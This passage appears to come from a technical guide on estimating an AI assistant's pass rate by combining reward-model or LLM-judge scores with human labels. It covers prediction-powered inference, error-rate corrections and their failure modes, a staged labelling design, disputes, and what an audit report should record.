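Here s is the scorer's pass rate on the batch, n the number of scored responses, d the rate of disagreement, g the gap between the two pass rates on the labelled sample, and m the number of labels. The first term is 0.81 × 0.19 / 20,000 = 0.000008, and the second is (0.14 − 0.06²) / 400 = 0.000341. The square root of their sum is the standard error, 1.9 percentage points. The labels alone have a variance of 0.74 × 0.26 / 400 = 0.000481, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

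A tuned version of the method gives the scorer a weight, λ:

estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (scorer's rate on the batch − scorer's rate on the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the scorer. The estimate here is most precise when λ is about 0.66, which gives 74% + 0.66 × 1% = 74.7%. The table shows the result of each method on the same data.

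| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone, uncorrected | 81.0% | 0.3 |
| Labels alone | 74.0% | 2.2 |
| Error-rate correction | 75.8% | 2.8 |
| Prediction-powered | 75.0% | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 74.7% | 1.7 |

The uncorrected figure has by far the smallest standard error, which ignores the scorer's mistakes, and is probably the furthest from the truth.

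Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models, using two OpenAI judges and human labels for only 10% of the comparisons. They repeated the random choice of labels 1,000 times. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The error-rate correction produced intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless for estimating a win rate. With only 40 to 50 labels per rival, none of the methods could have shown which model people preferred in a close contest.

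### Why the gain is small, and how to enlarge it

In the example, nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 labels. Scoring 200,000 responses instead of 20,000 would reduce the standard error only from 1.87 to 1.85 points. Once the batch is large, using a reward model's speed to score more responses therefore makes the corrected rate only slightly more precise.

Better agreement helps much more. If the scorer and the people disagreed on 5% of responses, with a gap of three points, the standard error would fall to 1.1 points. That is the precision of nearly 1,500 labels. For the tuned method on a large batch, the general rule is

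standard error ≈ standard error of the labels alone × √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the human labels. In the example ρ is 0.62, which removes about a fifth of the standard error. Halving it would take a correlation of 0.87.

Lyu and Thompson's judges were far below that level. After calibration, their scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, so the rule allows the spread of the estimates to shrink by at most 4.3%. In practice, using the scores changed the spread by between −4% and +2%. The correlation was low partly because each response had only one worker's rating, and no scorer can predict one person's quirks. Averaging several ratings per response would probably raise the correlation, but it would also use up the labeling budget.

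A scalar model offers an easier way to raise the correlation. Reducing its score to pass or fail discards the difference between a response just above the threshold and one far above it. The auditor can keep that information by converting each score to a probability with a calibration curve and using the probability in the formula in place of the verdict. Chen and colleagues simulated scorers with graded output and found that a flexible curve gave the narrowest intervals when the relation between score and quality was not a straight line. The auditor can fit the curve on half of the labels, measure its errors on the other half, and then swap the halves, so that the curve is never tested on the labels used to fit it.

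### When the corrections fail

A correction can reverse a comparison if the scorer's error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose the scorer flags 12% of responses from each version and has a true-positive rate of 80% on both. Its false-positive rate is 5% for the old version and 8% for the new one, perhaps because the new version writes in an unfamiliar style. Applying the old version's error rates to both gives 9.3% each. The new version's true rate is (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.80 − 0.08) = 5.6%, so the audit would miss a real improvement.

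Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case using exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but uncorrected verdicts from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

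The cause was the denominator of the formula, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which Fiedler calls J. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model gave the correct direction, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times too large, and its interval did not contain the true value.

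Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A clear difference shows that the models don't share error rates, but a correction that assumes shared rates can still be wrong without one. On maths, the two models were almost equally accurate and their values of J did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. It is safest to label responses from each version separately. For the same reason, a fairness audit needs separate labels for each group of users.

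The corrections also fail when the labeled responses are a skewed sample of the batch. In the factual-error example, an auditor who wants to see more faults might label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses. About 124 of the flagged ones and 4 of the unflagged ones would be faulty. Without weighting, these labels give a true-positive rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 28%, and the formula returns an impossible −23%. The auditor can fix this by weighting each group's fault rate by its share of the batch, which gives an estimate of 0.12 × 62.2% + 0.88 × 2.1% = 9.3%. The standard error is 1.0 point, compared with 1.5 points for 400 labels drawn without regard to the flag. Oversampling flagged responses is therefore useful as long as the auditor records each response's chance of selection.

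Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate when its labels come from an older audit with a different share of good responses. Lee and colleagues simulated a scorer that passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. If half of a batch is good, the scorer passes 60%. Suppose the old labelled set was 75% good. The scorer would also have passed 75% of that set, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction and leaves the estimate at 60%. The error-rate correction gives the right answer, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. But it requires the scorer's error rates to have stayed the same, and a new version's changed style could alter them.

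Finally, both methods correct the scorer towards the human labels, including their mistakes. If 9.3% of responses are faulty and graders mislabel 5% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, they will mark 13.4% as faulty. More labels would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. The audit can reveal some of the graders' mistakes by having two people grade part of the sample independently and a third settle their disagreements, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the graders share.

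### Getting more from a small number of labels

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce the number of labels an auditor needs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the scorer's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the labels and verdicts most probable. With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible, so the method restricts each one to a range that is calculated from the labelled sample and should contain the true value with 75% probability. If the scorer caught 30 of 37 faulty responses, for instance, its estimated true-positive rate would have to lie between roughly 0.72 and 0.87.

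The restriction makes the estimate steadier but can bias it, because the true value will sometimes fall outside the range. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Splitting the batch by the judge's confidence and estimating each part separately brought the reduction to about 30%. These gains were largest when there were few labels. When a company is likely to dispute the result, a slightly wider interval from an unbiased method may be easier to defend.

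In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) choose which responses people should label. They have several other language models grade the whole batch, then calculate how closely the judge agrees with those models. Next they draw 20 random subsets, each containing the number of responses they can get labeled, and calculate the same agreement within each subset. People label the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the whole batch.

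Compared with labelling a single random subset, the method reduced the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which saves about $1,042 if an expert charges $500 an hour and each label takes five minutes. The method does better on average, but it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials.

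Metric Match estimates how well a judge agrees with people, not how many responses are acceptable. It is useful for choosing a scorer early on. Because it deliberately picks one of 20 subsets to label, the auditor shouldn't treat those labels as a simple random sample in the corrections above.

### A staged design

An auditor can combine a reward model, a generative judge and human graders. The reward model scores all 20,000 responses, and a calibration curve turns each score into a probability that the response is acceptable. Responses above 85% are clear passes and those below 15% are clear fails. The remaining 5,000 go to the judge. People then grade a random sample from each group, without being told what either scorer decided.

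| Route | Responses | Graded by people | Acceptable | Contribution to pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 13,000 | 200 | 184 (92%) | 59.8 points |
| Uncertain, judge passes | 2,800 | 80 | 60 (75%) | 10.5 points |
| Uncertain, judge fails | 2,200 | 80 | 28 (35%) | 3.9 points |
| Clear fail | 2,000 | 40 | 4 (10%) | 1.0 point |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 | | 75.2% |

Each route contributes its share of the batch multiplied by the share of its sample that people accepted. Clear passes contribute 65% × 92% = 59.8 points. The standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for 400 labels drawn from the whole batch. Chen and colleagues describe a more general form of this calculation, in which each label's weight depends on the response's chance of being selected.

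The clear passes need some of the labels, even though the scorers have their highest error rate on uncertain cases. There are so many clear passes that they contribute about 60% of the variance in this example. If the auditor trusted both scorers and used no labels, the estimated pass rate would be 15,800 / 20,000 = 79%, almost four points too high. Most of the excess comes from about 1,040 unacceptable responses among the clear passes.

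The auditor has to set the cut-offs before anyone sees the labels and give every response some chance of selection. Random samples can still miss rare faults, so an auditor looking for those also needs a targeted search.

Staging saves little money on a batch of this size. At the earlier estimate of $82 per 100,000 responses for a 70B judge, sending it 5,000 responses instead of 20,000 saves about $12. The saving is worthwhile for millions of responses, or with an expensive hosted judge that reasons at length. On a small batch, the auditor could run both scorers on every response and use their combined verdicts to divide the responses into groups for labelling.

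### Reasons and disputes

If the company disputes a failed response, a judge's critique, unlike a bare score, may include a specific claim that the company can check. For example, if the claim is that the response gives the wrong dose of a drug, the company can look up the dose in a medical reference. This is useful whether or not the claim led the judge to its verdict.

But refuting the critique doesn't show that the verdict was wrong. A critique can omit what influenced the verdict, as GPT-4o's did when Marioriyad and colleagues swapped invented dates.

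Editing the response gives better evidence of what affects a score, and it works for both kinds of scorer. The company could remove the sentence about short blue wavelengths from the sky answer and have the auditor rescore it. If the score fell from 2.3 to 1.4, the sentence mattered. If removing bold type had the same effect, the company would have grounds for complaint. Anyone with the reward model's weights can repeat this test, but a hosted judge may have changed since the audit.

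Neither kind of evidence replaces a human decision on the disputed response. Revising the overall pass rate after successful appeals would bias it in the company's favour, because the company has no reason to appeal responses that passed by mistake. If it appeals 500 failed responses and people overturn 100 of the verdicts, changing those 100 raises the pass rate by half a point, with no matching correction for mistaken passes.

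A fairer procedure is to let the company challenge the human labels instead. New graders would review the disputed labels mixed with undisputed ones, including passes, without knowing which were disputed. The labels deserve close attention because each one stands for many responses. In the staged example, each label on a clear pass represents 65 responses, so changing one moves the pass rate by 0.3 points and changing six moves it by about two.

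### What the report should record

Researchers have proposed several checklists for reporting evaluations by language models. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers whether the model evaluated other models' outputs or annotated human-written text. The one in *JudgeMoE* (2026) covers the score range and the rule for extracting the score, including whether the score came from the written grade or from token probabilities. That choice can affect results. In *JudgeMoE*'s tests of combined judges, the average rank correlation was 0.26 with written grades and 0.31 with probability-weighted scores.

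Fiedler's checklist concentrates on the statistics. It lists the quantity being estimated, the correction, the source of the labels, the scorer's error rates and the kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. Norman and colleagues add chance-corrected agreement, tests on two different kinds of benchmark, order swaps and repeat runs. The last two matter mainly for judges.

For a scalar scorer, the combined record might look like this:

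| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact quantity, such as the share of responses that medical graders would accept, and the population of prompts it covers |
| Batch | Every prompt and response with its hash, how the auditor chose the prompts, and any responses left out, counted by version |
| Scorer | Model and tokenizer revisions, chat template, software, number format, and results of the acceptance test |
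| Scores | The raw score for every response, before any activation, threshold or rounding |
| Rules | Thresholds, tolerance for ties and calibration curve, with the date the auditor fixed each one |
| Independence | The scorer's base model and training data, and the developer's statement of what it used to train the assistant |
| Bias tests | Each edit, the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and results by user group |
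| Labels | Each response's chance of selection, the random seed, instructions to graders, every individual grade, and how often graders agreed |
| Errors | Counts of scorer verdicts against human labels, separately for each version and group |
| Result | The uncorrected rate, the rate from labels alone and the corrected rate, each with an interval |
| Disputes | Who may challenge a label, who reviews it, and every change made after the first result |

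If the audit also uses a judge, the record should include the judge's full instructions, settings and raw outputs, because a rerun may not produce the same outputs.

The small table of verdicts against labels lets a reader check much of the result. In the pass-rate example, the scorer and the labels agreed on 280 passes and 64 fails, and disagreed on the other 56 responses (40 one way and 16 the other). With these four counts and the scorer's 81% pass rate, a reader can recalculate every row of the earlier comparison of methods. Reporting all of those rows also makes it harder to choose a correction because of the answer it gives. The auditor should name the main method before seeing the labels. If J is low or differs between versions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for an estimator that gives a better number.

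When a batch contains private conversations that the auditor can't publish, the auditor can publish the hashes, scores, counts and code, and let an independent party rerun the scorer on the original text under a confidentiality agreement. That party should also be able to draw a new random sample and have different people grade it.
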